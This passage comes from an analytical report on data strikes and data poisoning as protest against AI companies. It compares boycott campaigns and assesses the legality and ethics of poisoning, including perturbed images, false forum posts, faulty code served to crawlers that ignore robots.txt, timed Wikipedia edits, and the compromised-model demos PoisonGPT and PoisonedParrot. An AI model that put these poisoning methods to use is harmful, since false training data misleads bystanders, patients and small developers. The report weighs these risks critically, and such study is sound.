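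This conflicts with the original Glaze tests, in which most of the protection survived compression. The methods differed. When a model's output was uneven, Nasyrov and colleagues generated up to 25 pictures and kept the best three, but a determined imitator would do the same. An artist who tests the copy stored on her own computer may learn little about the copy an imitator downloads.

AI assistants can take over some of this work. A current coding agent could probably have repaired the Mist software and trained the eight models. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* predicts that AI will make campaigns easier to organise, for example by building websites and solving participants' technical problems. It also argues that an owner who sells a capable assistant will struggle to lock customers in, because they can use it to export whatever they want to take to a competitor.

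These are reasonable predictions, but none of the surveys or usability tests measured how much an assistant helps. An assistant can't tell an artist which method a future imitator will use or whether a secret commercial filter has discarded the picture. Imitators can use an assistant too. Most of the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed refuse to use generative AI at all, though they have some of the strongest reasons to use a cloak.

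### Campaigns compared

Campaigns usually withhold several things at once. A company loses business and future data when users leave its service, and labour when moderators or couriers stop working. The publicity may also damage its reputation. Owners have responded very differently to these losses.

| Campaign | Demand | Participants and duration | Effect on the service | Owner's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
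| Reddit blackout, 2023 | Affordable access for outside apps | Moderators of more than 7,000 forums, most for two days | Large parts of the site closed; a brief outage | Kept its prices, exempted some accessibility apps, threatened to replace moderators |
| Stack Overflow deletions, 2024 | No supply of answers to OpenAI | Unknown number, over several days | Very little | Restored posts and suspended accounts |
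| #DeclineNow at DoorDash, from 2019 | About $7 or more per delivery | Online group of about 40,000 by 2021; number who declined orders unknown | Not reliably measured | Allowed refusals but rewarded high acceptance rates |
| Ride-hailing log-offs at a Washington airport, 2019 | Higher fares | Drivers waiting at one airport, for minutes at a time | Fares rose briefly | Uber had earlier called the practice impermissible |
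| Video-game performers' strike, 2024–25 | Consent and pay for AI copies of performers | A union contract covering about 2,500 performers, for nearly 11 months | Some games appeared without certain voices | A contract with rules on consent and disclosure |
| QuitGPT, 2026 | Leave ChatGPT over political donations and a military contract | 1.5 million, later 2.5 million, by its own count; at least four months | A jump in uninstalls | An assurance about who could use the service |

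In 2023 the discussion site Reddit began charging for the interface that outside programs use to fetch its posts, partly to make AI developers pay for training data. The prices also threatened apps that many readers and volunteer moderators relied on. Moderators responded by making their forums private, which hid the posts from readers, search engines and crawlers and left many links in Google's search results not working. Reddit still had every post, and in 2024 it licensed them to Google for a reported $60 million a year. The moderators' real leverage was their unpaid work, and Reddit countered it by warning that it would replace them.

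**Stack Overflow**, a question-and-answer site for programmers, announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024. Some users deleted their best answers or replaced them with protest messages. The site restored the answers and suspended some accounts, in one publicised case for seven days. Public archives also held copies of the answers already. The deletions were the purest data strike of the six but probably the least successful, because the users did not control the stored copies.

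The company behind the site had conceded more a year earlier, when volunteer moderators across its network stopped work from June to August 2023 over a policy that restricted when they could remove AI-written answers. The company negotiated new rules with them and made commitments about public access to the site's data. It could restore deleted answers with a few clicks, but it relied on the moderators to remove spam every day.

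DoorDash couriers in #DeclineNow refused low-paying deliveries, hoping the dispatch algorithm would raise its offers. Each refusal changes the data the algorithm receives, but the campaign mainly withholds labour. Some members said they earned more, but this doesn't prove that DoorDash raised its offers, because a courier who accepts only the best orders would see her average pay rise anyway.

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Contesting Algorithmic Systems* explains why such campaigns are difficult. When a platform matches workers to jobs and has more workers than it needs, the workers have little or no leverage. If 100 couriers are waiting for 60 orders and 30 refuse to work, the other 70 can still deliver everything, and the company notices nothing until 41 refuse. The institute's research suggests dividing workers into groups that refuse in shifts. Because 40 of the couriers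 would be idle anyway, taking turns staying offline costs them less than a general refusal.

Drivers at Washington's Reagan National Airport told a local television station in 2019 that they switched off their apps together shortly before flights landed, waited a minute or two for the fare to rise, and then came back online. Passengers paid the higher fares. A small group was enough because the pricing algorithm reacts to the number of drivers available at one place and moment, not across the whole city.

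Companies can use recordings of video game actors' voices and movements to build AI copies of them. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike in July 2024, and members approved a new contract in July 2025. Companies now need a performer's consent to make such a copy, and performers can suspend their consent to new AI-generated material during a strike. Otherwise, a company could respond to a strike by using the recordings it already has. This is the clearest concession about data in the table, and performers won it by withholding labour through a union.

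### QuitGPT

The QuitGPT boycott asks people to stop using ChatGPT. One of its complaints is that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to a political group supporting Donald Trump. The campaign grew rapidly after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of Defense at the end of February 2026, shortly after its competitor Anthropic refused one.

The organisers' figures are hard to interpret because they cover different actions. Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, reports their claim that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, which included sharing messages about the boycott. A later figure of 2.5 million, in FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, also combines people who cancelled, people who pledged to stop and people who only spread the news. In June, Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) gave a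 figure of 700,000 for pledges to cancel, a narrower category, so the lower number doesn't mean that the campaign had shrunk. No figure shows how many people cancelled and stayed away.

Outside measurements by the analytics firm Sensor Tower, cited in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*, show that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on 28 February, to nearly four times the normal daily number. The figure covers only that day, and removing the app does not delete the account or its conversations. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, reports that Anthropic's chatbot rose to the top of Apple's chart. Some of its new users may have come because of the publicity around Anthropic's refusal and never heard of QuitGPT.

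Any pressure on OpenAI came from lost customers and bad publicity, and hardly at all from lost data. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so even if 1.5 million people had left entirely, they would have been about 0.17% of the total, and losing their conversations would hardly affect a model. But if all 1.5 million had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $30 million a month, which a company would notice. The real loss was certainly smaller, since many participants only shared a message and many users pay nothing.

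OpenAI responded to the criticism. According to SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal*, the department had confirmed that agencies such as the NSA, which conducts electronic surveillance, would not get access to OpenAI's services unless the contract changed. It is unclear how much the boycott contributed to this, because many others were criticizing the agreement at the same time.

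The QuitGPT campaign was still active in June, when Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, described it as youth-led and noted that OpenAI was considering selling shares to the public. That may make the company care more than usual about its reputation. QuitGPT also had an advantage over protests against Facebook, because ChatGPT users can move to a similar product without losing touch with friends. In September, Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, called for a boycott of the whole technology. People who join his boycott can't switch to a competitor, and would-be protesters in the survey by Li and colleagues mentioned the lack of an alternative more than any other obstacle.

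### The free-rider problem

The model that Hardt and colleagues use shows that joining a campaign may not be worthwhile when people who take no part share the benefits. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and it can defeat a campaign that would have benefited everyone.

Suppose 10,000 couriers could each gain $100 from a pay rise, and joining the campaign costs each $20 in lost orders. If they all join and win, each is $80 better off. But one courier's participation might raise the chance of success by only a tenth of a percentage point. That is worth 10 cents to her, so if she considers only her own income, she stays out. If couriers campaign by refusing orders, she can also accept the ones the others turned down.

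Data strikers also lose their personalised recommendations, and Vincent and Hecht say this may make participation hard to sustain. Fans who add a song to a playlist give up very little, and a Glaze user hopes to protect her own style, so neither needs much solidarity to take part. The airport drivers received their reward within minutes and waited in the same place, where they could probably see who was cooperating.

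Campaigns can also reduce the number of decisions people have to make. One Reddit moderator could close a forum with millions of readers, whether or not they supported the blackout. Carbonmade's default refusal applied to artists who had never thought about crawlers. A union can negotiate for all its members, although few of the visual artists surveyed by Jiang and colleagues had one. For looser groups, Li and colleagues suggest tools that show participants how many others are taking part and what the protest is costing the company, based on earlier findings that visible progress keeps people involved.

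### Campaigns that leave no record

The comparison above is biased because it draws on famous campaigns. The press would probably never mention twenty illustrators who removed their portfolios and changed nothing. Organisers also have reason to report the largest number they can defend, and companies have reason to say that a protest made no difference. Reddit's chief executive, for example, told staff that the blackout had not noticeably affected revenue.

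Some successes are missing from the record as well. The airport tactic worked best while the companies didn't know about it, and the public learned of it only because drivers talked to reporters. A company may also quietly raise pay or drop a plan to avoid encouraging the next protest. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems has begun to systematically document platform workers' organising efforts, which may eventually add smaller campaigns to the record. Until then, six well-known cases can show how owners can respond, but they are not enough to calculate a success rate.

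## Legal and ethical analysis: who bears the risk

People who join a data campaign may risk a lawsuit or a criminal charge. Courts in the United States and Europe have often ruled on companies that collect data, but no known decision in the US, the European Union or the United Kingdom settles whether someone may legally poison a model's training data. Any forecast has to start from laws on hacking, contracts and copyright, which legislators wrote for other problems.

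### Refusing to supply data

Nobody has a general duty to publish, so people may take down their own pictures, close their websites or stop using a service. A contract can limit this freedom, since an artist who has licensed her work can't simply withdraw it. Competition law can limit it too, and in 1990 the US Supreme Court treated a boycott by self-employed lawyers who wanted higher fees as illegal price-fixing. The airport drivers who logged off together to raise fares may have come close to illegal price-fixing, but customers who leave a chatbot do not.

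American law offers little help when a company ignores a robots.txt file. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and Mashable, sued OpenAI under this rule, alleging that OpenAI's crawler had copied articles despite robots.txt instructions not to. Judge Stein (2025) dismissed the claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, comparing the file to a "keep off the grass" sign. Three days later, Stein rejected a revised claim, which alleged that OpenAI had deliberately reconfigured its crawler to bypass such files.

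These rulings concern only the DMCA. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Is Your Site's Robots.txt Giving Content to AI Models for Free* names breach of contract as the other main legal theory, though a site would have to show that the crawler's owner had agreed to its terms. The motion did not cover Ziff Davis's central claim, that training on its articles infringed copyright.

A working barrier has more legal force than a request. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes a dispute over SearchGuard, the CAPTCHAs and other checks that keep automated programs out of Google's search results. Reddit accused Perplexity and a scraping company, SerpApi, of getting past these checks to collect Reddit users' posts. The judge let most of the DMCA claims proceed, comparing SearchGuard to a door with face recognition, which controls access even though it opens for residents. But in Google's own suit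 against SerpApi, another judge permanently dismissed the claims about search results that contained no copyrighted material, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*. Both decisions came early in their cases, before any trial.

In the EU, a refusal that software can read may be legally binding. The 2019 copyright directive lets people copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of data), unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use. Zyte, which has an interest in the matter because it sells scraping services, complains in *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* that data-protection guidelines from summer 2026 would also turn robots.txt into a legal barrier.

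### Whether training is lawful

Someone who poisons a model can hardly claim to be resisting an illegal act if the training was legal. In the US, the legality of training depends on fair use, which allows some copying without permission. In 2025, judges largely accepted this defence for chatbots from Anthropic and Meta. Another judge rejected it for Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing search tool. IPWatchdog's *Copyright and AI Collide* (2025) concludes that the doctrine is not moving in a single direction. Stevens & Lee's *Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use* reports that an appeals court heard the Ross case on 11 June 2026, and predicts that the decision will matter well beyond legal research.

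The EU's highest court has not ruled on whether training AI models infringes copyright. In a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, the non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) recommended leaving the question open because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. Szpunar provisionally concluded that training does copy protected works, but that the exception for text and data mining can cover it. He was stricter about retrieval. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) summarises his view that a chatbot can infringe publishers' rights by scraping past a paywall or by giving an answer that lets readers skip the article, although facts remain free to use.

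National courts have reached different results on whether a trained model can itself be an infringing copy. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics. The same month, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about training, so the court didn't decide whether training is lawful. The UK's exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research.

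### Poisoning and computer-misuse law

Poisoning might fall under one of several criminal laws, which differ in the conduct they cover.

| Law | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, access offences | Entering a computer without authorisation, or going beyond what the authorisation allows | Intent to enter |
| The same act, main damage offence | Sending information or code that damages a computer without authorisation, including harm to the integrity of data or a program | Intent to cause damage |
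| UK Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 3 | An unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, plus intent or recklessness about impairing a program or the reliability of data |
| EU directive on attacks against information systems, 2013 | Seriously hindering a system by inputting data, or damaging or altering stored data, without right | Intent |

The American access offences fit poisoning badly. EFF's *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) criticises the act for never explaining what "without authorization" means, but a recent appeal clarified who counts as accessing a computer. Amazon had sued Perplexity over an AI agent that shops on users' behalf. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the appeals court held in August 2026 that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's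 computers when the agent shops there. The opinion, which Techdirt's *Perplexity stories* quote at length, defines access as "the act of entering a computer system itself" or a part of it. Under that definition, someone who puts a poisoned page on her own site and waits for a crawler to collect it does not enter anyone else's system.

The damage offence is a more serious risk because it doesn't require access. Prosecutors have also applied it to data. Foley & Lardner's *Press Delete, Go Directly to Jail* (2018) discusses a games-company employee who faced a felony charge for "damaging" his work laptop by deleting information. But it is unclear whether a model that has learned something false counts as damaged, or whether its owner authorised the change by fetching the file and training on it.

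In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails. An English court held that a company that accepts email doesn't consent to messages meant to disrupt its system. A model owner could argue that it likewise consents to receiving ordinary web pages but not harmful ones. However, the teenager sent the emails to the company's server, whereas a crawler's owner chooses to collect each page.

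### An artist who perturbs pictures on her own site

Suppose an illustrator applies Glaze to the watercolours on her website to prevent imitation. A crawler copies them from her site, but she never accesses anyone else's computer. The only person who loses is an imitator who gets a poor result. She has no duty to give strangers pictures suitable for training, so it is hard to see what law she would break.

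Nightshade carries slightly more risk because it is designed to make a model malfunction. A prosecutor could argue that an artist who used it knowingly sent damaging information. She could answer that she showed visitors her own picture with a true caption, and that the developer chose to copy it. The developer would also struggle to prove that one picture among billions did any harm. No court is known to have tested either argument.

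An artist who alters her pictures faces more legal risk if she has promised someone unaltered files. A company that bought the pictures as training data could sue her for breach of contract, or for fraud if she lied about them. An art platform's terms might also forbid altered uploads.

People who alter their own portraits or wear patterned glasses are usually in a similar position to the Glaze user. But passport offices require unaltered photographs, and France bans people from concealing their faces in public.

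### A user who posts false facts on a forum

A member of a bicycle forum posts that a certain brake never needs adjusting, hoping an AI service will repeat it. His account gives him permission to use the forum, and breaking its rules probably doesn't make his access unauthorised under US hacking law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't exceed authorised access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The forum can delete the post, close the account and perhaps sue for breach of contract.

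What the prankster intended and whom he harmed matter more, because people read the forum too. Few of them will believe an absurd claim about a politician, but a lie about a named mechanic could be defamation. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 makes it an offence to send a message one knows to be false, without reasonable excuse, intending to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to its likely audience. A prankster who only wants to embarrass an AI company doesn't have that intent.

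But a rider could still follow the advice and crash. She might sue the prankster for negligence, arguing that he should have foreseen the crash, and the AI service for repeating the advice. The law has no settled rule for dividing responsibility between them.

### A site owner who serves faulty code to disobedient crawlers

In the third case, a programmer lists some pages in robots.txt and fills them with faulty code, so that only crawlers that ignore the file collect it. Again, the crawler accesses his computer without his accessing its owner's. The owner can hardly complain of deception, since the programmer had used robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from those pages. But the programmer can't claim that the crawler broke in, because after the Ziff Davis rulings, ignoring robots.txt looks more like disregarding a notice than bypassing a lock.

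His intent makes this the riskiest of the three cases. He chooses code because it is harmful and sends it to particular recipients. If he gets it from Poison Fountain, a prosecutor can cite the campaign's stated aim of damaging AI systems as evidence of his own purpose. In the UK, the prosecutor might need to prove only recklessness.

No court has ruled on a case in which someone published web pages to make an AI model worse. A company that wanted to sue the publisher in the US would usually have to show losses of at least $5,000 in a year. The cost of investigating might count toward that amount, but the company would have difficulty proving that the pages made its model worse. The harm could also reach programmers who use the model and have no quarrel with the publisher.

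A site can show crawlers something different from what people see without causing harm. Signal Census' *Reddit v. SerpApi* (2026) recounts Reddit's claim that it planted a post visible only to Google's crawler and found it in Perplexity's answers within hours. The decoy provided evidence of scraping and damaged nothing. A site owner who serves an error message or obvious nonsense to crawlers that ignore the site's rules takes less risk than one who serves them buggy code that looks correct.

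### Self-defence and civil disobedience

An illegal act may still be morally justified. *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (Stuff, 2026; first published by The Conversation), by three Monash University researchers, places poisoning in a tradition of sabotage that includes hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls. It cites the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system".

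Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change laws or policies. Secret data poisoning doesn't meet this definition because it isn't public, and announcing the poison makes it easier to filter out. Self-defence can be secret, but it allows only what is necessary to stop a wrong, and only against the wrongdoer.

Both justifications depend on four premises:

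1. The model owner wrongs people by taking their data.
2. Milder remedies fail.
3. The harm falls on the wrongdoer.
4. The means are proportionate to the wrong.

Many lawyers would dispute the first premise. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026* (2026), a consensus is forming among American judges that training a general-purpose model is "highly transformative", which favours fair use. Human artists also learn from pictures they never paid for. Critics reply that a lawful practice can still be unjust, and that no art student produces thousands of substitutes for a teacher's work in a day. This reply is convincing for an illustrator who loses clients to imitations, but less so for someone whose forum post is one of billions. The premise also has to be true of each owner separately, and a developer that obeys every refusal may still collect poisoned data from a copy on another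 site.

On the second premise, Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, defends the EU's opt-out as a balanced remedy, provided that refusals follow a clear, machine-readable standard. Meta funded this work. Lawsuits can also succeed, as when Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies of their books. Others doubt that ordinary contributors have such options:

- *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) argues that technology platforms have long enforced copyright for powerful corporations at the expense of independent artists.
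- *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026), a paper from Sony AI, finds that opt-outs, licensing and litigation give rightholders only limited influence over training.
- Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, notes that no competition authority has found that publishers can bargain with Google, as Szpunar's opinion assumes.

Even if milder remedies fail, poisoning is hard to call a necessary last resort unless it works better than they do. There is little evidence that it does, since owners can filter or clean many poisons and no campaign is known to have won a concession this way. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that people can manipulate models quite easily, but doubts that this counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

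The third premise is the weakest for most kinds of poison. The Monash researchers concede that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning may add to the harms it is meant to oppose. A defender of poisoning can answer that the company is to blame for selling an unreliable product, and that an embarrassing failure today may prevent a worse one later. That argument may justify a harmless demonstration like the hot-dog ranking, but it doesn't justify exposing patients to false medical advice, because they neither took the data nor agreed to the test.

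It is hard to keep data poisoning proportionate. One artist's poisoned picture does almost no damage, so it puts almost no pressure on the model's owner. If thousands of artists together do enough damage to matter, they also affect everyone who uses the model, and they can't recall the pictures once the owner makes amends. The law has long distrusted traps that work without anyone present to judge the situation. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), Iowa's Supreme Court made the owners of an empty farmhouse compensate a trespasser wounded by their spring-loaded shotgun. A poisoned picture is far less dangerous than a shotgun, but it is also indiscriminate, and can damage a student's project as well as a greedy company's model.

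Glaze is therefore the easiest to defend morally, because it affects only people who try to copy one artist's style. FunPoison is nearly as easy to defend when a dataset's owner announces its use and gives authorised users a clean copy. False facts and secretly broken code are much harder to defend.

### Harm to bystanders

People who read AI answers are the most obvious bystanders. DuckDuckGo, for example, showed users false reports that two politicians had died. Readers can check a surprising claim about a president, but other errors are harder to notice. *What is AI poisoning* (Mirjalili, 2025) describes PoisonGPT, a model that researchers deliberately compromised to show that a model can spread falsehoods while otherwise seeming normal. A doctor or patient may therefore get no warning that an answer is false.

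Tools aimed at crawlers can also harm blind people, for example when a font gives a screen reader the wrong words. Disability law in the US, the UK and the EU requires many businesses to make their services accessible, so a shop that used such a font without a reliable alternative might break the law.

Small developers are probably more exposed to poisoned data than large ones. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) points out that the usual filters rely on the assumption that a document's surface quality reflects its content, which nobody had tested on fluent text that is deliberately wrong. If the assumption fails, a developer with no other checks would train on such text. The paper also cites research showing that for about $60, an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of a large public image collection by buying expired web addresses that the collection still listed. Universities and small companies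 depend on such collections. A large owner can pay for licensed data, run code to test it and hire people to check the rest. Successful poisoning might therefore strengthen the large companies that many protesters most want to weaken.

AI developers and the public both rely on Wikipedia. The Monash researchers list editing it among the ways to poison data without special skills. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but Nover reports in *Warning* on research into edits timed so that model developers copy them before they are removed. A false sentence could then stay in a training set long after an editor had deleted it from Wikipedia. Volunteers who didn't build the model would have to do the extra checking.

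Withholding data can also harm bystanders. Techdirt's *Scraping stories* warns that blocking automated access hinders journalists, researchers who investigate discrimination and shoppers who use price-comparison tools. It acknowledges that AI bots can slow websites down or take them offline, so some operators block bots just to keep their sites running.

### Propagandists and marketers

People with much worse motives use the same methods. The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning* (2025) reports that Pravda, a network of Russian propaganda websites, publishes vast amounts of material and has influenced popular chatbots, according to the monitoring company NewsGuard. Data poisoning also interests military lawyers. Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) suggests that it may prove central to military operations that rely on AI.

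The law is clearer for marketers who plant comments to win a chatbot's recommendation than for protesters, because consumer-protection rules in the US, the UK and the EU already ban fake reviews. Enforcement depends on someone noticing that, for example, a comment recommending a restaurant came from the restaurant itself.

An attacker could even use poisoning to fabricate grounds for a lawsuit. *PoisonedParrot* (2025) demonstrates an attack that makes a language model reproduce copyrighted text, and warns that copyright trolls, who enforce their rights opportunistically for money, might use it. Because such attacks are possible, a developer facing a real complaint from an author could claim that someone had planted the evidence.

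This gives model owners a good reason to filter out poisoned data, whoever made it. A filter built to catch propaganda and hidden advertising is likely to remove some protesters' work as well, because it can't detect motives.
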